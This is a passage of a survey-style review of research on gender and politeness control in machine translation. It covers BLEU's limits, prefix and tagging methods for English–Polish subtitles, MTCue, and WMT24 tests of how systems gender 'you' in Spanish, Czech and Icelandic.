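| French, accuracy on masculine words | 58.7% | 60.3% |
| Italian, BLEU | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| Italian, accuracy on feminine words | 33.7% | 44.7% |
| Italian, accuracy on masculine words | 47.6% | 51.0% |

Judged by BLEU alone, the tag did nothing for French and slightly harmed Italian. This is partly because only about 2,000 of the test's 30,000 words showed gender, and partly because the French average combined a gain of 1.2 points on sentences with feminine words and a loss of 1.1 on those with masculine words.

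Bentivogli and colleagues also found a way to get more information from BLEU. For each reference translation they wrote a second one with the genders swapped and everything else unchanged. They then calculated

gender difference = BLEU against the correct reference − BLEU against the swapped reference

Word choice and fluency affect both scores about equally, so most of their influence cancels out in the difference between the scores. For French, that difference rose from 2.1 points without the tag to 3.6 with it. The same calculation for the monologue would have separated the effect of "she" from the effect of "said". Bentivogli and colleagues similarly argue that the original experiment's BLEU gains can't safely be attributed to better control of gender.

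Other researchers have found the same problem. *MuLER* (2023), which proposes a more detailed way of scoring translations, found that pairs of sentences differing only in gender still had a BLEU score of 0.8 out of 1. *GATE X-E* (2024), a test of rewriting translations in another gender, instead counts how many outputs match the reference exactly, because often only one or two words should change.

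A useful test needs to measure general translation quality as well as count the correct gendered forms. When Vincent and colleagues gave one of their Polish systems a single fact at a time, it had an agreement score of 100 per cent but a lower BLEU score than the system given no facts. It had learned to force gendered words into the translation, sometimes by turning "you" into "I".

### Checking the grammar

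Moryossef and colleagues knew that BLEU couldn't show what had changed, so they also examined the Hebrew grammar. They used a parser, a program that identifies each word's grammatical features and its relation to the other words, to find sentences with *ani* ("I") as the subject. They then recorded the gender of the verb or adjective that went with it, using a third category for forms spelled the same in both genders.

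Without a prefix, the translations had far fewer feminine forms than the human subtitles. Adding "He said:" lowered the number, "I said:" left it roughly unchanged, and "She said:" raised it substantially, but not to the level of the subtitles. These counts are much better evidence than the BLEU scores. They also confirm that "I said:" improved BLEU without making more of the speaker's verbs feminine.

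To see how the translations addressed the audience, the researchers compared how often "you" was singular or plural. Google's system used the plural much less than the subtitles did, and adding "to them" brought the proportion much closer to that of the subtitles. The parser counted forms over the whole monologue, so the result doesn't prove that the plurals were in the right sentences. The singular may well be correct in places, such as when a comedian acts out a conversation with one person.

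### The untested half of "she told him"

The experiment shows that a prefix can change the number of "you", but it doesn't show whether a prefix can change the gender. A feminine "you" would normally have been wrong in this monologue, because a theatre audience is plural and usually mixed, and the normal Hebrew "you" for such an audience is the masculine plural *atem*. Philologos gives the example *Ha'im atem shom'im oti?* ("Do you hear me?") in *Female Citizens and Male Citizens of Israel*.

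Moryossef and colleagues tried the prefixes "to him" and "to her", but published only BLEU scores for them. Replacing "him" with "her" raised BLEU by 0.05 points after "He said" and by 0.16 after "She said". These differences are tiny, and even larger ones would mean little. The masculine and feminine singular forms of "you" are both wrong for a theatre audience, so the system could have followed the prefix perfectly without matching the subtitles any better.

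Some indirect evidence suggests that the method would work. If "to them" makes "you" plural, the system must be connecting "you" with the listener in the prefix, and the same connection could carry gender. But the prefix "She said to her:" scored slightly higher than the correct "She said to them:", and the researchers suggest that "her" strengthened the feminine throughout the sentence. If so, a prefix such as "He told her:" might also make the male speaker's own verbs feminine.

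A simple, direct test would be to translate lines spoken to one person, once after "She told him:" and once after "She told her:", and count the masculine and feminine forms of "you" that differ in spelling. Repeating the test with "He told him:" and "He told her:" would show whether the listener's gender was affecting the speaker's words.

### Ten languages, one sentence each

Moryossef and colleagues also asked native speakers of ten languages for an English sentence whose translation depends on the speaker's gender, and translated each sentence once with "He said:" before it and once with "She said:".

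| Result | Languages |
|---|---|
| Correct gender with both prefixes | Hebrew, Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian, Polish |
| Masculine with both | Portuguese, Russian, Catalan |
| Feminine with both | Czech |

In Polish, "I am nice" correctly became *Jestem miły* for a man and *Jestem miła* for a woman. In Russian, "I wrote a message" stayed masculine even after "She said:". In Czech, the verb in "I gave her the flower" was feminine even after "He said:", perhaps because "her" influenced the system.

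The trial used only one sentence per language, so it can show that the method sometimes works but not how often. The sentences also differed, so the method may have worked in Polish but not in Russian because the Polish sentence, "I am nice", was easier. None of the sentences tested the gender of "you".

Despite the Polish result, Vincent and colleagues left the prefix out when they compared methods for translating film dialogue, because they judged that it could not handle the gender of several addressees or the level of politeness. English "them" has no gender, so "She told them: Are you blind?" doesn't indicate whether the Polish should be the masculine *Jesteście ślepi?* or the feminine *Jesteście ślepe?* "She told him:" also doesn't indicate whether she calls him the informal *ty* or the formal *pan*.

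A longer prefix might get around this. "She told the two women:" specifies gender and number, and "She politely told the gentleman:" suggests *pan*. But a longer prefix also gives the system more to interpret correctly, and "said" had already changed more than the grammar. The method also relies on behavior that the system learned by accident, and the company that runs it could remove that behavior in any update without knowing.

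### From prefixes to instructions

*MTCue* (Vincent, Flynn and Scarton, 2023) also uses descriptions of the situation in ordinary English, but takes them as a separate input, so there is no translated prefix to delete. The system converts each description, such as "I am a man" or "I'm talking to a group of people", into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences of similar meaning, and uses these lists while translating.

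The researchers first trained the system on subtitles with other kinds of context, such as the plot, the genre and the previous lines. Without training on examples labelled for gender or politeness, it reached 80.25 per cent accuracy on a Polish test of the speaker's gender and the addressee's gender, number and level of politeness. This was 12 points better than a system with no context. With 190 labelled examples it passed 90 per cent, and with 5.1 million both it and a tagging system passed 99 per cent. These scores combine all four attributes, so they don't show accuracy on the addressee's gender alone. Unlike the prefix, the method requires a specially built translator.

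Large language models let a user describe the addressee in an instruction, without retraining the model or adding words to the text. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers and found that researchers working with these models were controlling gender with instructions and sample translations. It also found that the models still default to the masculine.

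Some of these prompts resemble the old prefix. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), the sample answers state which gender a person in the text uses, then give the translation. The model is supposed to find that gender in the source text, which it can't do for "I love you" on its own. For such sentences, *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) uses sample translations to get the model to produce both a masculine and a feminine version.

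## English to Polish: nine methods compared on television dialogue

Television companies often keep records of who speaks each line and to whom. A Polish translator needs four facts from such a record: the speaker's gender, the addressee's gender, the number of people addressed, and how polite the speaker is being. Vincent and colleagues built nine English-to-Polish systems that accept all four. Each system takes in the facts at a different point, so comparing them shows how much that choice matters.

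The researchers wanted the facts to change only the grammar of the translation. If a woman says "I was", the Polish has to be *byłam*, not *byłem*. But women and men may also prefer different words, and a system can pick up such habits from its training data. *Context-Based Personalisation in Neural Machine Translation of Dialogue* (Vincent, 2023) gives the example of French *crois* ("believe"), which men use more often than women. A system that used that verb more often for male characters would be changing what they say because of their gender. Vincent and colleagues treated such changes as unwanted and measured them separately.

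### Reading the facts from the Polish

Subtitle files don't show who is speaking to whom. The researchers therefore inferred the facts from the Polish word forms, much as the Microsoft team had done with Arabic. Their program, which they call the Detector, uses a parser to find how the words in a line relate to each other and a second tool, Morfeusz2, to analyse the form of each word. It then applies a set of rules:

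- For the speaker's gender, it finds a word in the first person singular and checks whether the word it depends on is masculine or feminine.
- For politeness, it looks for *pan*, *pani* and their plurals, but ignores them when they are only titles, as in "Ms Smith". It also counts *proszę* ("please") as polite if the English has no "please", so "Go ahead" translated as *Proszę kontynuować* is a polite line.
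- For the addressee's gender, a polite title is enough. In familiar lines, the Detector looks for the same patterns as for the speaker, but in the second person, and also checks comparisons and vocatives.
- For the number of addressees, it uses the verb ending or the pronoun, *ty* for one person and *wy* for several.

Nouns with a fixed grammatical gender, such as *tchórz* ("coward"), caused the most trouble. The researchers found no general way to separate them from nouns that do show a person's gender, so they made a list of nouns to ignore. Their first pass had found 223,000 lines in which a noun was the evidence for gender, with about 9,000 different nouns. They put 6,800 of these on the list, which left 67,300 lines. Without the list, about seven in ten of the noun-based labels would have relied on words that can't show a person's gender.

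To check the Detector, a native speaker labelled 1,000 random sentence pairs and highlighted the Polish words that proved each label. Averaged over the four facts, the Detector's precision was 99.82 per cent and its recall 99.17 per cent. The Arabic rules reached at most 71.4 per cent recall for any label. The job is easier in Polish because its spelling shows the endings that written Arabic normally leaves out.

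The Detector repeatedly made two kinds of error. When a line switches from one addressee to two, as in "Go help her. Maybe you two will figure it out together", it picks singular or plural by which has more matching words. It also misread some short expressions, such as the tag question *prawda?* ("right?") and *kimś* (a form of "someone"), because the parser attached them to the wrong words.

The check provides little evidence about rare forms of address. Only about 700 of the 2.9 million labelled training lines politely address several women, so a random sample of 1,000 lines probably contained none of them.

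### Fourteen groups of lines

Vincent and colleagues first trained an ordinary translation system on 10.8 million sentence pairs, which took 66 hours on a single graphics processor. They then made nine copies, added a different control mechanism to each, and trained them further on the 2.9 million lines in which the Detector had found at least one of the four facts.

These lines fall into 14 groups. Nine are the combinations of gender, number and politeness that give the nine translations of "Are you blind?". The other five are:

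| What the Polish shows | English | Polish | Training lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is speaking | I'm an amateur. | *Jestem amatorką.* | 419,900 |
| A man is speaking | I'm all alone. | *Jestem całkiem sam.* | 743,600 |
| One addressee, familiar, no gender | I got you something. | *Przyniosłem ci coś.* | 326,800 |
| Several addressees, familiar, no gender | You need to leave. | *Musicie wyjść.* | 315,900 |
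| Polite, no gender or number | Go ahead. | *Proszę kontynuować.* | 33,500 |

A single line can show facts about both people. *Przyniosłem ci coś* reveals one familiar addressee, and its verb also reveals a male speaker.

Men speak 64 per cent of the lines that show the speaker's gender, so the training data favour the masculine for "I" as well as for "you". The researchers balanced the test data, using about 800 lines for each gender of speaker and 200 for each of the other groups, except polite address to several women, which has 100. A system that defaults to the masculine therefore scores lower on this test than it would on ordinary subtitles.

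In practice, a record may include the speaker's gender but not the addressee's, or nothing at all. To prepare the systems for this, the researchers hid the labels of half the lines at random and gave random labels to half of the unlabelled pairs, as Sennrich and colleagues had done for German politeness. They made a new choice on each pass through the data, so the same line would appear both with and without its labels. It is not entirely clear which pairs got the random labels, since Vincent reports that every line kept for this stage showed at least one fact.

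### Where the facts go in

All nine systems consist mainly of an encoder, which turns each piece of the English sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which uses these vectors to write the Polish sentence one piece at a time. Each possible value of a fact, such as "female addressee" or "several addressees", also has a vector, whose numbers the system learns during training.

Three of the systems use tags, which the researchers added to the English sentence, to the beginning of the Polish sentence, or to both. When the Polish sentence has tags, the system has to produce them before the translation.

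The order of the tags can affect the translation, even though it carries no meaning. In *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, Schioppa, Sokolov and colleagues (2021) used three tags to control length, politeness and word order in English-to-German translation. They found that rearranging the tags moved the BLEU score between 26.58 and 27.32. Vincent and colleagues put their tags in random order to avoid this problem.

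Averaging removes the question of order. If a line comes with *n* facts, *t*₁ to *tₙ*, and E(*t*) is the vector for one fact, the system uses

E(*T*) = (E(*t*₁) + E(*t*₂) + … + E(*tₙ*)) / *n*

Five of the systems use this average, each in a different way. One adds it to the vector of every English word before encoding. Another adds it to every output of the encoder, as Schioppa and colleagues proposed. Of the remaining three, one inserts the average as an extra English word, one puts it in place of the marker that starts the Polish sentence, and one does both.

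The ninth system adjusts the decoder's last step and leaves the encoder unchanged. In that step, the decoder scores each of the 16,000 word pieces it could write next. For each fact, the system adds a fixed amount, called a bias, to each score. For example, "female addressee" might raise the score of a feminine ending and lower that of a masculine one.

### What the researchers measured

The Detector did the counting for the agreement score, which covers only translations that mark the fact in question.

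A second measure shows whether the facts change sentences that shouldn't depend on them. The researchers took 1,000 such sentences, translated each with one set of facts *A* and again with the opposite set *Â*, and compared the two translations:

AmbID = chrF++(translation with *A*, translation with *Â*)

If the facts make no difference, the two translations are identical and the score is 100. A lower score means the system rewords sentences because of who is speaking or listening.

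Vincent and colleagues tested each system both with one fact about a line and with all the known facts about it. For "I like you", spoken politely to several women, the single-fact test of number would give the system only the fact that there are several addressees.

| Where the facts go in | Agree, one fact (%) | BLEU, one fact | Agree, all facts (%) | BLEU, all facts | chrF++, all facts | AmbID |
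|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 74.35 | 23.13 | 74.35 | 23.13 | 46.60 | |
| Tags on the English | 99.03 | 25.52 | 99.39 | 29.16 | 52.41 | 95.87 |
| Tags on the Polish | 99.21 | 25.40 | 96.84 | 27.65 | 50.83 | 93.15 |
| Tags on both | 99.35 | 25.26 | 99.26 | 28.15 | 51.01 | 82.66 |
| Average added to each English word | 100 | 22.37 | 97.90 | 28.69 | 51.90 | 88.67 |
| Average added to encoder output | 99.96 | 23.61 | 98.24 | 28.56 | 51.77 | 87.76 |
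| Average as an extra English word | 83.42 | 24.39 | 99.30 | 28.98 | 52.23 | 95.58 |
| Average as the start of the Polish | 99.91 | 24.90 | 98.47 | 29.09 | 52.38 | 92.07 |
| Average as extra word and start | 99.87 | 25.08 | 98.55 | 28.77 | 51.94 | 92.37 |
| Bias on the output | 96.71 | 24.98 | 86.25 | 26.11 | 49.32 | 94.05 |

Among translations that showed a form, the baseline, which had no facts, used a wrong one about one time in four. With tags on the English and all the facts, the error rate fell to about one in 160. This system gained 5.81 chrF++ points and 6.03 BLEU points over the baseline and did best on AmbID, so Vincent and colleagues judged it the most reliable. It is also the simplest, because a developer only has to edit the training text, not the network.

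Its lead is narrow. Using the average as an extra English word gave nearly the same results when all the facts were available, but agreement fell to 83.42 per cent when only one was. Tags added to the English text still scored 99.03 per cent, so they are a better choice when records are incomplete.

The method of Schioppa and colleagues did worse than tags here, although it had done better in their own experiments. The difference may come from what was being controlled. Length varies by degree, which a vector can express by getting weaker or stronger, but a verb ending is either masculine or feminine.

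The output bias was the weakest method when all the facts were known. It adds the same amounts at every point in a sentence, which is probably too crude when "I" needs one gender and "you" another.

### How a system can score 100 per cent and translate worse

The system that added the average to every English word learned to turn "you" into "I", which produced a first-person verb that could carry the ending for the speaker's gender. With one fact, it reached perfect agreement but scored below the baseline on both BLEU (22.37 against 23.13) and chrF++.

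Suppose a woman says "You were late" to a male friend. The correct translation, *Spóźniłeś się*, doesn't show her gender, so it doesn't count towards the agreement score for the speaker. The mistranslation *Spóźniłam się* ("I was late") does show her gender, so it counts as correct. A system can therefore raise its agreement score by showing the requested gender even where the sentence shouldn't show it. This error lowers the BLEU and chrF++ scores because the human translation has a different verb form.

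### Who benefited most

chrF++ scores consistently improved more for feminine groups than for masculine ones. A masculine default in the baseline would explain this, since the baseline would already translate most lines with men correctly.

The systems improved significantly on the baseline for every group except polite address to several women, which a company would need when writing to the members of a women's club. This group had only about 700 training lines. Polite address to several men had about 2,700 and did improve, so the method doesn't seem to need very many examples. The test set for several women was also half the size of most others, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

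The published agreement scores combine gender with number and politeness, so they don't show how often the baseline addressed a woman as a man, or how much of the 25-point improvement came from correcting that mistake.

### How far the results carry over to real records

The Detector took the facts in the test from the human Polish translation of each line, not from a television company's records, so they were correct by construction. They also gave the systems a hint about the translator's wording. If the translator had rendered "Understand?" as *Zrozumiałeś?*, the Detector recorded that the addressee was a man, but if the translator had chosen the neutral *Rozumiesz?*, it recorded only that there was one familiar addressee. A real record would list the man in both cases, and the system might then use a gendered verb where the translator had not. The gain of 6.03 BLEU points is therefore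 probably larger than a subtitling company would see.

Real records can also be wrong, for example by listing Mark as the addressee of a line that Anne says to a waitress. Sennrich and colleagues found that a politeness tag lowers BLEU if it doesn't match the human translation, and the Polish systems have no safeguard against the same problem. An agreement score of 99 per cent means that they almost always follow the record, so they would usually follow its errors too.

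Part of the gain over the baseline may come from the extra training. The baseline had only the first stage, while all nine systems were trained further on lines full of gendered and polite forms. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same extra training without the facts. But the system that used tags on the English scored 25.52 BLEU with one fact and 29.16 with all of them, without being retrained in between, so the additional facts must account for the 3.64-point difference.

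The Detector both labelled the training data and scored the results. If it consistently mistakes an expression for a polite plural, the systems can learn the error from its labels and then be scored as correct when they repeat it. The Detector's precision and recall are above 99 per cent, so this can't distort the comparison with the baseline much. But small differences, such as 99.39 against 99.30 per cent, are too close to the Detector's error rate to be meaningful.

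The labels also reflect Polish grammar more closely than the actual gender of the people addressed. The Detector labels familiar lines to mixed groups "masculine", as it does lines to several men. In the training data, the label "mixed" appears only in polite lines, where *państwo* marks a mixed group. A user who knows that Anne is speaking familiarly to a man and a woman therefore has to enter "masculine" to match the training data.

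There is no label for a non-binary character. Adding one would be technically easy, and Vincent and colleagues expect their approach to work for non-binary forms once enough data exist.

### Describing the scene in sentences

Vincent criticises tagging because a system can use only the labels it was trained on, and because somebody has to know in advance which facts matter and write rules to find them. MTCue, a later system that takes context as ordinary English, was an attempt to avoid both problems.

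For a man speaking politely to a mixed group, the researchers gave MTCue three short descriptions: "I am a man", "I'm talking to a group of people" and "Formal". A separate language model turns each description into a vector of 384 numbers, and a second encoder processes these vectors alongside the encoder for the English sentence. At each step the decoder consults both encoders and adds up the results:

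*T*′ = *S*′ + *C*′

where *S*′ is what it takes from the sentence and *C*′ is what it takes from the context.

To find out how MTCue could follow such descriptions without labelled examples, Vincent and colleagues removed parts of the system or of its training context, which consisted of up to five earlier lines and six details about the film or series, such as its country and age rating. They tested each version on a different set of lines from the main test:

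| Version of MTCue | Accuracy on the four facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.35 |
| Without the film details | 83.41 |
| Without the earlier lines | 74.64 |
| With vectors that ignore similarity of meaning | 70.16 |
| With random context | 68.44 |
| Without context | 67.53 |

The system evidently learned mostly from earlier lines of dialogue, and film details slightly hurt its results. That makes sense, because characters say things like "I'm a mother", while an age rating doesn't indicate who is in the room. Giving similar descriptions similar vectors also mattered, because it let the system apply what it learned from "I'm a mother" to "I am a woman". Each version was trained only once, so the two-point difference for film details could be chance.

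In one of the published examples, a system without context translated "So then you confronted Derek" with the masculine verb form *skonfrontowałeś się*. MTCue, which was given the context that the addressee was a woman, produced the correct feminine form, *skonfrontowałaś się*.

In a second example, a woman tells a man, "I just didn't want you to think you had to marry me." The system without context made the speaker a man (*nie chciałem*) and the addressee a woman (*żebyś myślała*), and translated "marry me" with *za mnie wyjść*, which applies to a woman marrying a man. It had defaulted to the masculine for the speaker, and the mention of marriage apparently led it to use the feminine for the addressee. A system biased towards men can therefore still address a man as a woman when it has already made someone else the man. MTCue got both genders right and used *ożenić się*, which applies to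 a man marrying a woman.

With only a few labelled examples, MTCue beat a tagging system by 5 to 8 percentage points. The tagging system was 2 to 3 points ahead with between roughly 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the two performed equally well with millions. MTCue therefore has little advantage in controlling these four facts for English to Polish, where the Detector can label millions of lines with almost no effort. It would have an advantage in a language for which nobody has written a detector.

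The two systems performed about equally on ordinary Polish subtitles, where both had the earlier lines and film details. MTCue scored 29.36 BLEU and the tagging system 29.08. On COMET, which uses a neural network trained on human ratings, the tagging system scored higher, with 64.29 to MTCue's 63.46.

MTCue also learned to control politeness without labels, scoring 100 per cent in German and an average of 99.7 per cent in Russian. Even context that didn't mention politeness could work. "Then why are you still in my office?" led to polite translations throughout the German and Russian tests, much as a human translator might guess the tone from the setting. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried five contexts for each level of politeness and reported the best result.

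### Choosing from the system's own candidates

Another way to cope with few labelled examples is to generate many translations and pick one with the right form. Vincent describes a test of this for politeness in German and Spanish. The system's most likely translation had the requested politeness in about 85 per cent of cases, and at least one of its 100 most likely translations had it in 95.9 per cent.

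To find the best candidate, the researchers counted how often each word occurred in a few hundred polite and familiar sample sentences, then moved candidates with typically polite or familiar words up the list. With 100 candidates, this raised accuracy by about 10 points, nearly as much as a perfect choice would have. Picking the ideal candidate did not lower BLEU.

The experiment did not cover gender or Polish. In principle, the same step could look for *-łaś* instead of *Sie*, and a developer could add it without retraining the translator. It would fail whenever no candidate had the right form, which is a real risk for forms as rare as *panie* with a feminine plural verb.

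### Professional subtitlers

Vincent wrote the thesis in partnership with ZOO Digital, a subtitling and dubbing company in Sheffield, and used its software to test MTCue with professional translators. The translators corrected machine-translated subtitles for three types of television series and marked the errors. MTCue made significantly fewer context errors in French than systems that didn't use context, but the benefit in German was less clear.

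French subtitles test only part of the problem with "you". A translator has to choose between *tu* and *vous*, and some adjectives and participles show the addressee's gender. German has *du* and *Sie* but rarely marks the addressee's gender. Both languages mark it much less often than Polish does, so although these results show that context helps subtitlers, they don't show how many wrongly gendered verbs it would prevent in Polish subtitles.

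Vincent proposed a score for translations that have no human reference. It measures how much more likely the wording becomes given the character and scene, similar to what Fernandes and colleagues had measured for single words. The score suits matters of style, such as whether a line sounds like a particular character. For grammatical gender, Vincent still relied on the Detector, which gives a definite result for each ending.

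### Newer English–Polish tests

Later test sets for Polish cover politeness and other kinds of gender, but not the gender of the addressee. Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, wrote rules that search translated text for sentences whose correct translation depends on context. For Polish, their gender rules match English "it" with *on*, *ona* or *ono*, depending on the noun it replaces. Separate rules cover the choice between a familiar and a polite "you".

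*You Are What You Train* (2025), a study of how training data affects context-aware translation, uses these tests on systems that can see up to three earlier sentences. The test data include the distance to the relevant noun for pronouns such as "it", but no such distance for politeness. A system could do well on both the pronoun and politeness tests and still use masculine forms to address every woman.

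Other recent work concerns people whom a text mentions. Wróblewska and Żuk trained language models to translate into gender-inclusive Polish and counted the masculine generic as an error. Under their guidelines, "the most outstanding students" must become *najwybitniejsi studenci i najwybitniejsze studentki*, which names both the men and the women, and the verb must also appear in both forms.

The 2025 edition of PolEval, a competition for Polish language technology, included translation in both directions with the asterisk notation for inclusive forms. Wróbel's *Prompt-Based Gender-Inclusive Polish-English Translation* describes the winning entry, which used Bielik, a language model with 11 billion parameters, with instructions and sample translations but no further training. It scored 84.03 on chrF, a metric that compares only runs of characters. It did better from Polish into English,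 where it had to remove the inclusive forms, than from English into Polish, where it had to produce them. The same notation could give an unknown reader both endings of "you saw" in written text, but an actor dubbing a film has to say one of them.

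## English to Spanish, Czech and Icelandic: who is "you" in a written conversation

If a character in a novel says "You're stubborn" and the next sentence begins "She laughed", a human translator knows that "you" is a woman. *WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) tests whether translation systems can work this out too. The researchers wrote thousands of short passages, most of them conversations between two people, and collected translations into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic from more than 20 systems.

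The systems were entries in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation where many teams translate the same texts. Some were built only for translation, and others were general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The organisers also included commercial services under anonymous labels such as "ONLINE-A" and "ONLINE-B". All of these systems are now more than two years old.

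### One conversation, four adjectives

In every passage, adjectives describe "I" or "you". One of the patterns, filled in with four ordinary adjectives, gives:

> The man smiled. "I think I'm stubborn and you're curious," he said. She laughed back. "No, you're strict, but I'm generous," she replied.

All four adjectives need a gender in Spanish:

| Adjective | Whom it describes | Spanish | Nearest clue from another sentence |
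|---|---|---|---|
| stubborn | the man, speaking | *terco* | "man", one sentence earlier |
| curious | the woman, addressed | *curiosa* | "She", one sentence later |
| strict | the man, addressed | *estricto* | "he", two sentences earlier |
| generous | the woman, speaking | *generosa* | "She", one sentence earlier |

A system that translates one sentence at a time can still get the speakers' genders right, because "he said" and "she replied" are in the same sentences as the adjectives that describe them. It can't do this for the people addressed, because no sentence in the passage gives the gender of the person it is spoken to.

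If a narrator replaces the man ("I smiled", "I said"), nothing settles the gender of "stubborn" and "strict", while "curious" and "generous" still have to be feminine. The researchers built most of the test from such variations. Altogether it has 17,966 adjectives, and the passages settle the gender of 9,712 of them:

| Kind of passage | Gender settled | Gender open | Whom the adjectives describe |
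|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conversations | 9,360 | 3,120 | speakers and addressees |
| Characters with stereotypical descriptions | 352 | 4,224 | speakers only if settled, both if open |
| A stereotypical manner of speaking | 0 | 910 | speakers only |

The vocabulary consists of 350 adjectives, 44 occupations and 29 adverbs. Half the occupations are stereotypically female, such as "nurse", and half stereotypically male. The researchers labelled each adjective as stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral, as positive or negative, and as describing appearance or character. This let them separate the effect of a word like "pretty" from the effect of who is speaking to whom.

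A program finds each translated adjective and looks up its gender in online dictionaries. This handles irregular words such as Spanish *rosa* ("pink"), which ends in *-a* but can describe a man or a woman. If no dictionary lists the word, the program judges by its ending. It could therefore count *víktur* as masculine, an Icelandic word that one translation system apparently invented from "victorious". The task is easier than the Polish Detector's work with film subtitles, because the researchers know in advance which word to look for and whom it describes.

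The accuracy figures cover only translations with a masculine or feminine form. Like the agreement score, they leave out neutral ones.

### Secretaries, judges and analysts

In one passage, a chaste secretary describes herself or himself to a handsome analyst. If the passage continues "she said", the speaker's gender fits the stereotype of a secretary. If it continues "he said", it doesn't, but the adjective should still be masculine. Several systems often ignored the pronoun:

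| System and language | Speaker fits the stereotype | Speaker doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 99.0% | 52.7% |
| ONLINE-W, Spanish | 98.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4, Czech | 100% | 80.8% |
| ONLINE-W, Czech | 100% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, Czech | 100% | 64.0% |

ONLINE-W, at 41.4 per cent, followed the stereotype more often than the pronoun. But it made hardly any such errors in Czech, so a system with this weakness in one language doesn't necessarily have it in another. About half of the systems lost accuracy when the speaker didn't fit the stereotype.

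All of these figures concern speakers. The person addressed is only "the handsome analyst" or "the grizzled judge", with no pronoun, so neither a masculine nor a feminine translation of the addressee can be wrong. The experiment therefore can't measure how often a stereotype overrides the stated gender of "you". A version ending "he told her" would make this measurable.

In the passages that leave gender open, a little over half of the adjectives describe addressees. In Spanish, Claude 3.5 never used a feminine form for a character with a stereotypically male description, but used one 39.1 per cent of the time for a character with a stereotypically female one. GPT-4's figures were 0 and 27.4 per cent. So even a "pretty nurse" of unstated gender usually got masculine adjectives. The character's description affected the choice much more than the adjective's associations did. Dawkins and colleagues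 did not report speakers and addressees separately here, so the effect could be stronger for one than the other.

How the narrator speaks also affects the gender used in translation, though these passages contain only "I". When translating sentences such as "I think I'm courageous" into Czech, a research system called CUNI-MH used masculine forms 62.1 per cent of the time if the narrator spoke in a stereotypically masculine way, such as "suavely", and 5.0 per cent of the time if the adverb was stereotypically feminine, such as "gently".

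### Guessing from the other person's gender

Some systems base one person's gender on the other's. In Spanish, Claude 3.5 made a narrator of unspecified gender feminine 41.9 per cent of the time when the other person was a man, but only 7.4 per cent when the other person was a woman, so it tended to give the two people different genders. The system IKUN tended to give them the same gender, with feminine forms 25.6 per cent of the time opposite a man and 72.6 per cent opposite a woman. These percentages again combine "I" and "you".

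Neither assumption is an error while the narrator's gender is open. It becomes one when the passage gives both genders and they don't match the assumption. The next table shows accuracy on passages without stereotypes:

| System and language | One gender given | Both given, same | Both given, different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-B, Czech | 76.0% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| ONLINE-A, Czech | 73.6% | 56.2% | 92.6% |
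| AMI, Icelandic | 74.1% | 89.0% | 60.7% |
| Command R+, Spanish | 98.7% | 79.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4, Spanish | 99.2% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3.5, Spanish | 99.7% | 92.4% | 99.7% |

The first three rows look like the output of systems that identify the speaker's gender from the text but guess the addressee's. Half of the adjectives describe the speaker and half the addressee. A system that got every speaker right from "he said" or "she said" and made every addressee masculine would be right about all the speakers and half of the addressees. It would score 75 per cent in every column, which is almost exactly what ONLINE-B scores in Czech.

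If a system instead gave the addressee the opposite gender to the speaker, it would score 50 per cent when the two people have the same gender and 100 per cent when they don't. ONLINE-A comes close to this in Czech. A system that copied the speaker's gender would score 100 and 50 per cent respectively, and AMI's Icelandic results lean that way. This explanation is an inference from the totals, because the published results don't give accuracy for "I" and "you" separately, but it accounts for three very different rows. It also means that a system can score 75 per cent even if it addresses every woman as a man.

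The guess can vary by language. ONLINE-A favoured mixed pairs in Czech, but in Spanish it did better when both people had the same gender (82.8 per cent) than when they didn't (66.8 per cent).

The three language models in the table must have used clues from other sentences to reach 99 per cent in the first column, because half of the adjectives there describe an addressee. But when both people had the same gender, the error rate rose to 14 per cent for GPT-4 and 20 per cent for Cohere's Command R+.

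Dawkins and colleagues trace many of these errors to adjectives that appear before the passage introduces the person they describe. Suppose a man says "I think you're stubborn", and the passage continues: He laughed back. "No, I'm curious," he replied. A system that defaults to a conversation between a man and a woman will translate "stubborn" as the feminine *terca*. It will then probably use the feminine *curiosa* too, perhaps for consistency, even though "he replied" is in the same sentence.

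These passages are also harder to understand than the ones about a man and a woman. In "The man smiled … he said. He laughed back", only the word "back" hints that the second "He" is a different man. A novelist would probably write "The other man laughed". If a system treats the second "He" as the same man, the passage gives no information about the addressee's gender. Some of the drop in the middle column may therefore come from the wording rather than from an assumption about couples.

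That assumption may come from fiction. Writers find it easier to distinguish two speakers when one is "he" and the other "she", so mixed-gender pairs may be over-represented in the text the models learned from.

### Why "you" is harder than "I"

To separate these influences, the researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The outcome was whether an adjective came out masculine or feminine. The factors included the person's true gender, the other person's gender, whether the adjective described the addressee, and whether it came before the addressee's introduction. Some of the coefficients for Spanish were:

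| Factor | Command R+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a man addressed as "you" | +2.12 | +0.95 |
| Describes a woman addressed as "you" | −4.06 | −6.02 |
| Comes before the man's introduction | +1.83 | +1.47 |
| Comes before the woman's introduction | −2.48 | −1.69 |

A positive number means a feminine translation is more likely, and a negative one means it is less likely. All eight numbers show a shift towards the wrong gender. Being the addressee makes the right form less likely for both women and men, and the effect is larger for women.

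On the log-odds scale usual for this kind of regression, −4.06 means that the odds of a correct feminine form are about 58 times lower for a woman being addressed than for a woman speaking. The difference in accuracy can be much smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If the system were right for 99.9 per cent of women speaking, it would be right for roughly 94.5 per cent of women being addressed.

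In these passages, an adjective that comes before a person's introduction always describes an addressee, so both effects apply to "curious" in the first example. This is a problem when translating fiction, where an author often reveals whom a character was talking to only when that person answers. A language model reads the whole English passage before it writes any Spanish, but it doesn't always use the information that comes later in the passage.

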